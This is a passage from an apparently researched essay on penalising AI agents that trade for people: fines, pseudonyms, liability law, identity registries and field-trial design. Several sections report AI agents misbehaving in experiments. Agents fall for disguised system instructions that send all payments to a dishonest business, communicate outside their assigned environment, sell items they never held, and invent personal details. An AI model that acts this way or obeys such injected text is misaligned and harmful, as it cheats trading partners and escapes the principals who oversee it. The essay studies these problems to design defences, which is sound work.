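Gupta and colleagues do not state the last figure, but it follows from their overall average of 21.0. Groups with punishment alone lasted the shortest time, and adding imitation made little difference. Voting helped more, and groups lasted longer with voting alone than with voting and imitation. One reason may be that overfishing agents can be the ones doing best at any moment, so imitation spreads the behaviour the norm is meant to prevent. Voting alone worked especially well for groups that started with selfish instructions, which lasted 38.2 rounds.

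The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds and the other two models averaged 32.3.

Punishment might even have shortened some runs, since a penalty reduces an agent's wealth and a run ends when the first agent starves. To find out, researchers would need to run the language models without punishment, as Gupta and colleagues did with the simple programs.

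## Whom a penalty reaches when an agent acts for a person

When the Controller fined a firm in the Cournot experiment, the fine reduced a simulated profit and no person lost money. On a real platform, a fine for a false listing comes out of the principal's account, and the agent that wrote the listing usually owns nothing. The fine can change what happens next only if the agent, the developer of its model or the principal responds to it.

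### How a fine can change conduct

For the agent to adjust, it has to notice the fine and connect it with its own conduct, as the reflection prompt helped sellers to do, and its instructions have to make the principal's losses matter. But if lying is still profitable after the fine, an agent that responds to losses may learn to lie in ways the platform is less likely to notice.

**The developer retrains the model.** This is slower, but it can change every copy the developer runs. The developer first has to learn that its model writes false listings, and it needs a reason to care, such as liability or lost business. A customer who profits from the listings won't complain. Retraining doesn't change open-weights models that principals have already downloaded, and it can have side effects. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) mentions a model that advised an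 unhappy spouse to hire a hitman after researchers had finetuned it on insecure code. A developer would have to test the retrained model on much more than listings.

**The principal instructs, restricts or replaces the agent.** This is the most direct response, because the principal pays the fine. It fails if the principal gains more from the violation than they expect to pay. A seller who makes 40 on each mislabelled item and expects to pay 30 per item in fines has no reason to step in, and may tell the agent to carry on.

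A principal who loses money from the violation may also fail to notice. Suppose an honest agent earns 100 a month. A lying agent earns 130, but has a one-in-ten chance each month of a fine of 400. It makes only 90 on average, so the deterrence condition holds. But if the principal tries out the lying agent for six months, there is a 53% chance that it is never fined and earns 30% more than the honest agent every month. A principal who sees only the profits will then keep it without knowing that it lies. With a fine of 80 and a one-in-two chance of detection, the lying agent would still make 90 on average, but the chance of six months without a fine would be under 2%. A platform that can't detect more violations could at least send complaints to principals as they come in.

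### Returning under a new name

A principal can ignore a fine if it can abandon the fined account and open another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market where new names are free. Traders meet in random pairs and can see the past conduct attached to each name. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. A share α of the traders leaves after each round, and newcomers take their places.

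When names are permanent, traders can deal honestly with everyone except those who have just cheated. But if traders can freely replace their names, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Established traders can discourage this by treating newcomers badly, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues". With α = 0.1, cheating earns an extra 1, and established traders have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of encounters with them to cancel that gain.

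This lowers average income by about 5% when traders stay for ten rounds on average, and by about 14% when they stay for four. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does much better. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

Honest newcomers bear this burden, which grows as traders stay for less time and would be especially heavy for agents that exist for a single job. A platform can reduce it by attaching the record to the principal, who will usually stay longer than any one agent.

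An entry fee for each new name would replace the dues, but it affects rich and poor traders differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy traders care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. With the payoffs above, a fee would have to exceed 100 to deter a wealthy trader from cheating and returning, but a poor trader who stays ten rounds earns only 10 in total. A lower fee would let in more poor traders but would not stop wealthy ones from cheating.

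Friedman and Resnick's solution is an identifier that each trader can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks who the trader is and certifies the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that resembles signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Traders keep their privacy but cannot discard their identifier and start again under a new one. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue identifiers to principals, because a principal can create as many agents as it likes. It would also have to find out who is behind each company, since companies are easy to set up too.

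A good record can itself tempt an agent to cheat. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, consider an agent that customers trust with more business as its reputation grows. Let v be the value of the business it handles in a round, f the share it earns as an honest fee, θ the share it could steal, and κ the cost of starting again under a new name. If we ignore future trade and the cost of doing good work, cheating is profitable when

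(θ − f)v > κ.

With f = 10%, θ = 50% and κ = 50, this happens once v exceeds 125. An agent might therefore be honest while small and cheat after it has grown. The future business it would lose by cheating raises that threshold, but not by much if the agent can quickly rebuild a reputation under a new name.

Gatta and colleagues add a stake, proportional to v, that the agent forfeits if it cheats. If v = 1,000 and tying up money costs 5% a round, the stake has to be about 368 to remove the immediate gain from cheating. This costs an honest agent about 18 a round out of fees of 100. If the enforcer misses some thefts, the stake has to be larger, which costs honest agents more.

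### Many copies of one model

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection.

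Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals. They argue that the law needs both, because principals cannot fully control their agents, and a sanction on the wrong agent will not deter the one responsible.

Thin identity is enough to send a fine to the right principal. The effect of penalizing the agent itself is less clear. If a platform excludes one copy, the principal can start another with the same model and prompt, which will probably behave the same way. If it excludes every agent that uses the model, it also shuts out honest principals. This could be very unfair, because whether a model cheats may depend on its prompt, as it did in the credence goods experiment. Excluding a particular combination of model and prompt would be more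 precise, but the principal could get around this by changing a few words of the prompt.

Copies also let a principal spread its violations over many accounts. Under rules like those of the Cournot institution, where the first violation brings only a warning, a principal with ten selling accounts could receive ten warnings before paying a fine. The platform can prevent this by counting violations per principal, if it knows which accounts belong to the same one.

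### A principal that cannot pay

A violator who disappears is easy to confuse with one who has no money, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier writers used the terms for the two interchangeably. Disappearing lowers p, the chance that the violator is penalized, which a larger fine can offset. Having few assets caps S, the size of the penalty, so increasing the fine has no effect.

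*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that people treat any liability above their assets as if it were equal to their assets. Suppose an enforcer fines one violation in five, the fine is 1,000, and the operator of a selling agent owns 100. The operator expects to lose 20 per violation, rather than the 200 it would expect if it could pay in full. It therefore goes ahead with a violation worth 50, and would do so even if the fine were a million. If the enforcer could also seize the 50, the expected loss would still be only 30.

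To deter this operator, the enforcer must be able to take 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250. A deposit of 250 would be enough, but an operator with only 100 would have to borrow to post it or stay out of the market, even if it never intended to cheat.

Shavell wrote mainly about accidents, which matter here because agents also break rules by mistake. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 20% chance of causing others a loss of 1,000. Supervision costs 40 and reduces the chance to 5%, so it prevents an average loss of 150, well above its cost. But an operator with assets below 1,000 can lose only what it owns, even if it is liable for every accident. Supervision therefore saves it an average of 15% of its assets, so it will supervise only if it owns more than about 267.

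If an operator is liable only when it fails to supervise the agent, it can avoid all liability by supervising, which is worthwhile if it owns more than 200. This negligence rule gets somewhat better conduct from operators with few assets, but a court has to find out how the operator supervised the agent.

### Deposits, insurance and other people's liability

An insurer that can observe whether the operator in this example supervises the agent would charge a premium of 50 with supervision and 200 without it. The operator then has good reason to spend 40 on supervision, and one with assets of 100 can afford both the supervision and the premium. Compulsory insurance can therefore admit a careful operator that a large deposit requirement would exclude. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost millions but cost only about $100,000 on average. Requiring owners to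 have $2 million would keep out some who could pay for the expected harm.

The advantage disappears if the insurer can't observe supervision, because it then has to charge every operator the same, and a fully insured operator saves nothing by being careful. An operator with assets of 500 would have supervised its agent without insurance, so compulsory insurance makes its conduct worse. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about what insurers need to observe. Insurance also suits mistakes better than deliberate fraud, since courts may refuse to enforce a policy that covers wrongdoing.

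The law can also make someone else liable. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control the violator. A principal, a platform and a developer differ in the assets they have at stake and in their control over the agent.

| Who bears the loss | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, through a deposit | Supervise or withdraw the agent | The deposit excludes honest operators with little money |
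| An insurer | Charge more for badly supervised agents | It cannot price conduct it cannot observe |
| The principal | Change the instructions, restrict or replace the agent | It may own too little or not see how the agent got its results |
| The platform | Check listings, delay payments, close accounts | It may turn away new or small sellers to protect itself |
| The developer | Retrain the model and block some uses | It may not know what the principal asked for, and cannot recall downloaded models |

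A principal that wanted a false listing should bear the loss, and a deposit or delayed payment should be required in case it has no money. Making the developer liable here would mostly raise prices for honest customers. The argument for developer liability is stronger when agents with ordinary instructions make the same mistake for many principals, because one correction can prevent the mistake for all of them.

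### Who answers under current law

In the United States, an agent's contracts normally bind the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Under the federal E-Sign Act of 2000, courts cannot reject a contract only because a program helped to make it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

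Neither statute settles whether a principal must honour a deal it did not expect. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that principals of human agents are usually liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and that few legal regimes hold people responsible for what they could not foresee. It is uncertain how far these limits protect someone who tells a program to "go make $1 million". The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which courts often consult, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them rather than as agents in the legal sense.

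State law largely determines who is liable for harm outside contracts. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

The European Union mostly leaves its member states to decide who is bound by a contract. In a 2012 case about an automated flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a declaration made through a computer system comes from the person or company using the system, not from the system itself. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on those who provide or deploy AI systems but does not specify who must compensate a cheated trading partner.

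The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the buyer who overpaid 40 for the mislabelled item could not claim under it. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The buyer would have to rely on national contract and consumer law, mainly to claim against the seller's principal.

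The US and the EU already require online marketplaces to identify many of their sellers. The US INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to verify the bank, tax and contact details of anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new consumer goods totaling $5,000 or more in a year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small marketplaces to collect traders' identity details before they can sell to consumers. These rules apply whether a person or an agent writes the listings. They provide thin identity for much of online retail, but not for agents that sell services directly to one another.

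### Signed authorisation

Identifying the principal does not establish what the principal allowed. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, buyers sign a digital "mandate" that records what they allowed. Buyers who are present approve a particular basket and price, while those who will be absent sign limits in advance, and the agent can then buy within them.

Suppose the buyer of the mislabelled item signed a mandate with a spending limit of 60 and her agent paid 100. The mandate would prove that the agent exceeded its authority. If the limit had been 100, she could not deny that she authorised the purchase. The mandate would not establish in either case whether the item matched its listing, or what the seller had told its own agent to write. A signed listing would help more with that, because the seller could not later deny making the claim.

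Some payment systems do not identify a principal. With x402, which launched in May 2025, a program without a conventional account can pay for data or computing on the web using stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, would hold a customer's payment until an evaluator accepted or rejected the work. This could secure a payment even if nobody knew who the provider was, but only if the evaluator could judge the work.

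### Persistent identifiers and registration

ERC-8004, another Ethereum proposal, gives each agent a lasting public identifier that customers can attach feedback to. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity and distinguish it from an economic identity, which would tie the agent to a principal with something to lose. The identifier is also a type of token that owners can normally transfer, so a cheat might be able to buy an honest agent's record.

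*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) recommends decentralised identifiers, which an agent can carry between platforms and use to sign transactions. These would let an honest agent keep its reputation when it moves, but a dishonest principal could still create a new identifier unless someone limits how many each principal can have.

Hadfield proposes a public register of agents, modelled on company registration. A company has to file an address where courts can deliver legal papers, so someone can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. An agent's entry would show who answers for it. Those who deal with agents would have to check the register or face penalties themselves, and the authorities could cut off an agent's trade by revoking its registration. Unlike a fine, revocation works even if the principal has no money. But a principal could register a replacement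 the next day, unless the register also recorded the principal's violations.

When Hadfield wrote, the United States had no registration specific to AI, while China had registers for algorithms and chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires registration, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this duty covers only providers of a narrow class of high-risk systems. The duty generally wouldn't apply to an ordinary shopping or selling agent.

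Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from an August 2026 workshop, in which each agent would have a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. A private registry would record the principal behind each agent and disclose the principal's identity if the agent caused harm and the law required disclosure. A trading partner could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for details such as the agent's model and the limits of its authority. The registry would also have to keep track of agents that split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds.

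The proposal needs no new law, but checking registration would be voluntary, so unregistered agents could still trade with anyone who did not check. To protect privacy, the design uses "pairwise" identifiers, which in existing login systems differ from one service to the next. If they worked the same way here, two platforms could not tell that they were dealing with the same principal, and a cheat excluded from one could start again on the other. The registry could share a principal's violations without revealing its name, much as Friedman and Resnick's intermediary would issue one pseudonym for a whole market.

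Principals also need a reason to register. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach would offer them limited liability, which courts could set aside to enforce the rules. Limited liability might attract registrations, but it also reduces the assets a fine can reach, which worsens Shavell's problem unless registration comes with a deposit or insurance.

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold property and could be sued in its own name, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate to be legally valid. Its human owners would supply the thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge because the agents controlling an A-corp's resources would share control only with agents that have the same goals. This prediction assumes that future agents can recognise one another's goals better than humans can.

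According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill along these lines in August 2026, and a similar proposal had been introduced in Delaware a month earlier. They warn that people could use such entities to shift liability onto an agent. An A-corp that owned 100 could lose at most 100 to a fine of 1,000, like any other operator with 100, and its owners would be responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Hadfield therefore expects that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance to cover claims against them.

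## Whether results from simulated markets carry over

Lei and colleagues end their paper on TruthMarketTwin by claiming that its approach applies to any multi-agent setting with verifiable outcomes and enforceable penalties. These two conditions leave out several ways in which a simulated market differs from a platform where agents spend people's money. In full, the argument that a simulated result will carry over has five premises:

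1. The simulation has the payoffs that matter on the real platform.
2. Deployed agents respond to rules and penalties as the tested agents did.
3. The real enforcer can judge violations as well as the simulated one.
4. Agents cannot act outside the market that the researchers modelled.
5. Penalties fall on someone who is able to change the agent's conduct.

### Payoffs and responses

A simulation does not need realistic prices if agents care only about which option pays best. Lei and colleagues rely on this, since their predictions depend only on whether lying or honesty pays more. They chose their numbers so that lying paid more when there was no deposit and less when there was one. This is a fair argument for a calculating seller, provided lying and honesty rank the same way in each case on the real platform.

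The order can change with details that the simulation fixed. In TruthMarketTwin, the platform set all the prices, so sellers could not compete by cutting them. If they could, a seller with a mislabelled item that cost 2 to make could sell it at a profit for 3.50, a price that an honest seller whose high-quality item cost 4 could not match. Without deposits, honest sellers of high-quality goods would then have no customers if buyers always chose the lowest price. The GPT-5.1 consumers in the credence goods market came close to doing that.

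The tested models are often ones that people use, so in this respect they are better stand-ins for deployed agents than student volunteers are for professional traders. Some results also recurred across models. In the Cournot experiment, for example, enforcement lowered the collusion score in all six pairings.

But developers replace models within months, and principals write their own prompts. Whether the GPT-5.1 experts cheated depended largely on their prompts. The instructions in experiments also differ from those a working agent gets. Erlei and Meub called their agents "Player A" and "Player B", told them that the other seven players were AI agents, and quizzed them on the rules before they started. An agent that writes to a person about a used phone gets none of these cues, and may lie more often or less often as a result.

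### Judges, outside channels and principals

In TruthMarketTwin, the software knew the true quality of every item and decided every challenge correctly. A real platform can't look up an item's true quality, so it will make mistakes, and a fine or deposit that worked in the simulation may be too small. The platform does have a record of every message and payment that passes through it, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make it cheaper to enforce contracts and verify identities. They treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

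The assumption that agents stay inside the market is reasonable where one program carries every message and executes every action, as in a building's control system, but much less so for an agent with a web browser and an email account. Two sellers can agree on prices through another service, or a seller can ask a buyer to pay somewhere the platform's operator cannot see. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described agents that had communicated outside the environment assigned to them. Simulated agents usually choose from a fixed list of actions, so the results cannot include exploits that require any other action.

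Simulations also tend to leave out the principal. When a simulated seller agent loses money, the loss appears in its prompt and only the agent can react. On a real platform the principal can react too, so a fine could work better than in the simulation. It could also work worse if the principal does not notice the violation, cannot pay, or returns under a new name.

### Size, ranking and failure

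In the Cournot experiment, severe collusion was much rarer under enforcement than under a written prohibition. Someone might conclude that enforcement would have about the same effect in other settings, that it would work better there than a written prohibition, or only that a written prohibition can fail. These conclusions need very different amounts of support.

The size of an effect is the hardest result to carry over, because all five premises have to hold fairly closely. Deterrence has a threshold, so a slightly lower chance of a penalty can remove the whole effect. A designer therefore cannot get a safe estimate just by discounting the simulated effect by some margin.

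A simulation's ranking of institutions can still hold in a real market if real conditions weaken all of them equally, but they rarely do. Free new accounts weaken reputation systems more than deposits, while bad judges weaken deposits more. Suppose deposits prevent 80% of fraud in a simulation and ratings prevent 50%. If poor judging on the real platform halves the effect of deposits but leaves ratings unaffected, deposits prevent only 40% of fraud, which is less than ratings do.

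Institutions have ranked differently from one simulation to another, and between agents and people. Among the platforms that Ye and Steinhardt compared, the one that did best against agents told to abuse reports did worst against finetuned agents in the chatbot setting. Erlei and Meub report that the benefits of verifiability and reputation among people often reverse among GPT-5.1 agents, although some of the reversals seem to be due to chance. Liability did well with both people and agents, probably because it left the experts less to decide.

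The finding that a failure can happen needs the least support to carry over to real markets. Ye and Steinhardt showed that agents can use false reports to get honest rivals removed. This can happen on a real platform if rivals can report one another, the platform removes agents before investigating, and an agent gains when a rival is removed. A platform's owner can check all three conditions without running an experiment. The owner can't learn from the simulation how often it would happen, because that depends on which agents join.

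A successful exploit is stronger evidence of weakness than a successful defence is of safety, because an exploit needs only one sequence of actions that works, while a claim of safety covers every sequence an agent might try, including those the simulation did not offer. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers with access to deposits made no false sales in five runs under higher platform fees. Even if real sellers behaved exactly like the simulated ones, five runs without a false sale would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with false sales occurring in up to 45% of runs.

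Attackers also keep trying new prompts. If each prompt has an independent 2% chance of getting around a rule, someone who tries 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. They can then use that prompt on every account they own.

An exploit may exist only because of how the simulation was built. Sellers in TruthMarketTwin could lie without penalty if they posted no deposit, but that is little evidence that sellers could do the same on a platform where a bad rating drives buyers away. An exploit carries over only if each of its steps is possible on the real platform and participants there have an incentive to take them.

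### Agents trading employees' belongings

The experiment closest to a market where agents act for real people is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted items on Slack, a workplace messaging service, haggled, and closed deals without consulting anyone.

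Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same participants. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, and participants learned which one at the end. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to hand over the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

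In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, Opus got an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

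Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. That split could easily be chance. But with only 28 people, the usual standard of significance required a split of at least 20 to 8, so a modest majority may have been able to tell the difference.

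The experiment had little to enforce the deals. Anthropic settled the payments itself by adjusting the value of a gift card each participant received at the end, so a buyer could not withhold the money. Sellers brought the goods in person to colleagues they would see again, and one participant asked for a friendly agent for that reason. Anthropic describes no penalty for misdescribing or failing to deliver an item, and no procedure for disputes. The experiment shows that agents can make deals people are willing to carry out, but it did not test penalties.

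People whose results were a few dollars worse rarely seemed to know. That is still relevant to penalties based on complaints, which depend on principals noticing that something went wrong. But a worse price breaks no rule, and a buyer would much more easily notice that a bike never arrived.

The agents also made things up. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suggests that Claude was playing the part of a human online. This invention was harmless, but an agent that invented a detail about a bike's brakes would create a false listing that no principal had asked for.

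### Human buyers and staked claims

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested deposits with human buyers in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, which reports an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. AI agents engaged in deception, and requiring money behind a claim limited it. According to Lei and colleagues, the sellers were language models, and deposits also raised the profits of honest sellers.

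A working paper by the same four researchers, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), gives more detail on what is probably the same experiment, although it describes the sellers as adaptive bots rather than language models. Half of the participants bought in a market with only ratings, and the other half in one where sellers could also attach a deposit, called a truth warrant, to a listing. In each of up to seven rounds, participants saw seven products, all advertised as high quality, and could buy up to three.

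An item cost 10 without a deposit and 12 with one. The deposit was 8. A buyer who received a low-quality item could claim the deposit for a small fee, which the table leaves out.

| What the seller offers | Seller's profit if it sells | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, no deposit | 4 | 4 |
| High quality, deposit | 6 | 2 |
| Low quality, no deposit | 8 | −4 |
| Low quality, deposit claimed by the buyer | 2 | 2 |

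The working paper derives a minimum deposit equal to the selling price minus the cost of a low-quality item, which is 10 here. The actual deposit is smaller, so a liar who posts it still earns 2. This hardly matters, because an honest seller who posts it earns 6. Lying without a deposit is more tempting because it earns 8, but it works only if buyers accept items without one. A buyer who cares only about the average result should accept such items only if more than three-quarters of their sellers are honest.

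People favoured items with a deposit. The working paper estimates that a deposit raised sales of a product by 0.31 units a round and brought its first sale forward by more than three rounds. It estimates that one more point of reputation, measured as thumbs-up minus thumbs-down, raised sales by 0.16 units. The paper concludes that deposits were nearly twice as effective as reputation, but two more thumbs-up would have raised sales about as much as a deposit.

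Lei and colleagues argue that finding the same pattern with GPT-4o on both sides of the market helps to validate their simulation. False claims fell in both experiments, but the human buyers favoured items with deposits, while the GPT-4o buyers bought everything. Because the buyers behaved differently, a change in the rules could easily affect the two markets differently. For instance, if a larger deposit forced sellers to charge more, they would lose human buyers but not buyers that never refuse.

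The experiment with people was more realistic than many simulations in that sellers could switch to a new brand after any round at no cost. Switching erased their ratings but did not help them recover a forfeited deposit. The judging was less realistic, because a program that always ruled correctly replaced the jury of users that the researchers had in mind, and the software rated sellers on the buyers' behalf. The experiment is good evidence that people pay attention to deposits when judges are perfect.

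### Simulated delegation

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which up to 100 customers' agents bought from up to 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent searched for a restaurant or contractor with particular items and amenities, questioned the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible gains for customers.

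Agents did worse when they had more options. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model accepted the first proposal it received in 60–100% of cases. This could weaken reputation penalties on a real platform, because a seller with a poor record could keep its customers by answering quickly.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weights models to send all payments to the dishonest business. Whether a false claim is profitable can therefore depend on which model the buyer's agent uses. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may have other weaknesses.

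The agents in this market risked no penalty and did not learn from earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues mention refunds, reviews and ratings only as features that researchers could add. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) has since introduced a simulated market for testing whether agents preserve its stability and integrity.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed traders for longer in *BazaarBench*. They simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents bought and sold for fictional users over 30 days. They ran the simulation three times, each time with a different model controlling the agents. They then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran the copies for another seven days, with a chosen model and set of instructions controlling 20 of the agents. Agents could choose from 31 types of action, compared with five in Magentic Marketplace.

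Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and they did so more often when they had sales targets and deadlines. Deals that went through even though the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition made up 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals under ordinary instructions and 33.4% under instructions to exploit other traders. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items the sellers had never held.

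Both sides had confirmed these deals as complete, so a platform that judged sellers by their completed deals would have counted them as successes. Wang and colleagues could identify them because the simulator recorded who owned what. A real platform would have more trouble identifying them than the simulation suggests. But a person who had paid for a phone and received an empty box would probably not confirm the deal, so the simulation may overstate how much this kind of fraud earns.

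BazaarBench compares models and instructions rather than enforcement rules, and it runs each combination once. But Wang and colleagues have released the saved markets, so other researchers could add fines or deposits to identical copies and see what changes. The results would provide specific predictions to test in a field trial.

### A field trial

A platform's own enforcement records cannot show whether a simulated result has carried over. Account suspensions rise both when sellers cheat more and when the platform gets better at catching them. A trial would need random assignment and a separate measure of violations.

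Suppose a marketplace already lets people sell through agents. Researchers divide it into submarkets, such as used phones in one city, and randomly assign each submarket to one of three groups. They assign whole submarkets rather than individual sellers because a fine on one seller sends customers to its rivals, so the groups would affect each other. Agents in all three groups receive the rule and regular notices about it. The first group has no penalty, the second adds a fine, and the third adds a deposit. Comparing the first group with the other two separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wording.

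The stakes have to be real, so principals keep the profits and pay the fines from their own money, and they can rewrite or replace their agents whenever they like. They agree beforehand that the rules may vary, but the agents' instructions contain no mention of an experiment. The trial should last much longer than ratings take to appear, and the researchers should not announce the final day, because sellers could then save their frauds for the end.

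Inspectors then anonymously buy a random sample of items and compare each with its listing. They do not know which rule applies, and they do not report violations to the platform, because that would make penalties more likely than normal. They also review a sample of penalties to see how many fell on honest sellers. After the trial, researchers can compensate other buyers who lost money from the research budget. Incentives would change if sellers had to pay the compensation or if buyers knew about it in advance.

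The trial would have to be fairly large. If sales were independent, the inspectors would need to check about 430 under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false listings from 10% to 5%. But sales in the same submarket will resemble one another, because the same sellers account for many of them. If the inspectors checked 20 sales per submarket and the correlation between sales in the same submarket were 0.05, they would need about 840 sales under each rule, from 42 submarkets.

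Principals must also be free to join, leave and open new accounts. A strict rule might reduce fraud in one submarket by driving dishonest sellers into another, or it might drive out honest sellers who cannot afford the deposit. The researchers would need to follow principals across accounts and submarkets, even if the platform could not do so when enforcing its rules. They should group violations both by the rule each principal first faced and by the submarket where the sale took place, and record how many honest sellers left.

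Ordinary trading may never reveal the best way around a rule, so the researchers could pay a separate team to look for it in a few additional submarkets. The team would use accounts that look like any other, and the researchers would limit the losses it could cause and fully refund anyone it cheated. Keeping these submarkets out of the main comparison would prevent the planned attacks from distorting the estimate of ordinary fraud.

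Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish the simulations' predictions for each rule, including how large its effect will be and how it will rank against the others. After the trial, they can compare the inspectors' findings with the platform's penalties to estimate how often the platform penalises liars and how often it penalises honest sellers. The platform needs both rates to set a fine or a deposit, and researchers cannot get them from a simulation in which the software is given the truth.
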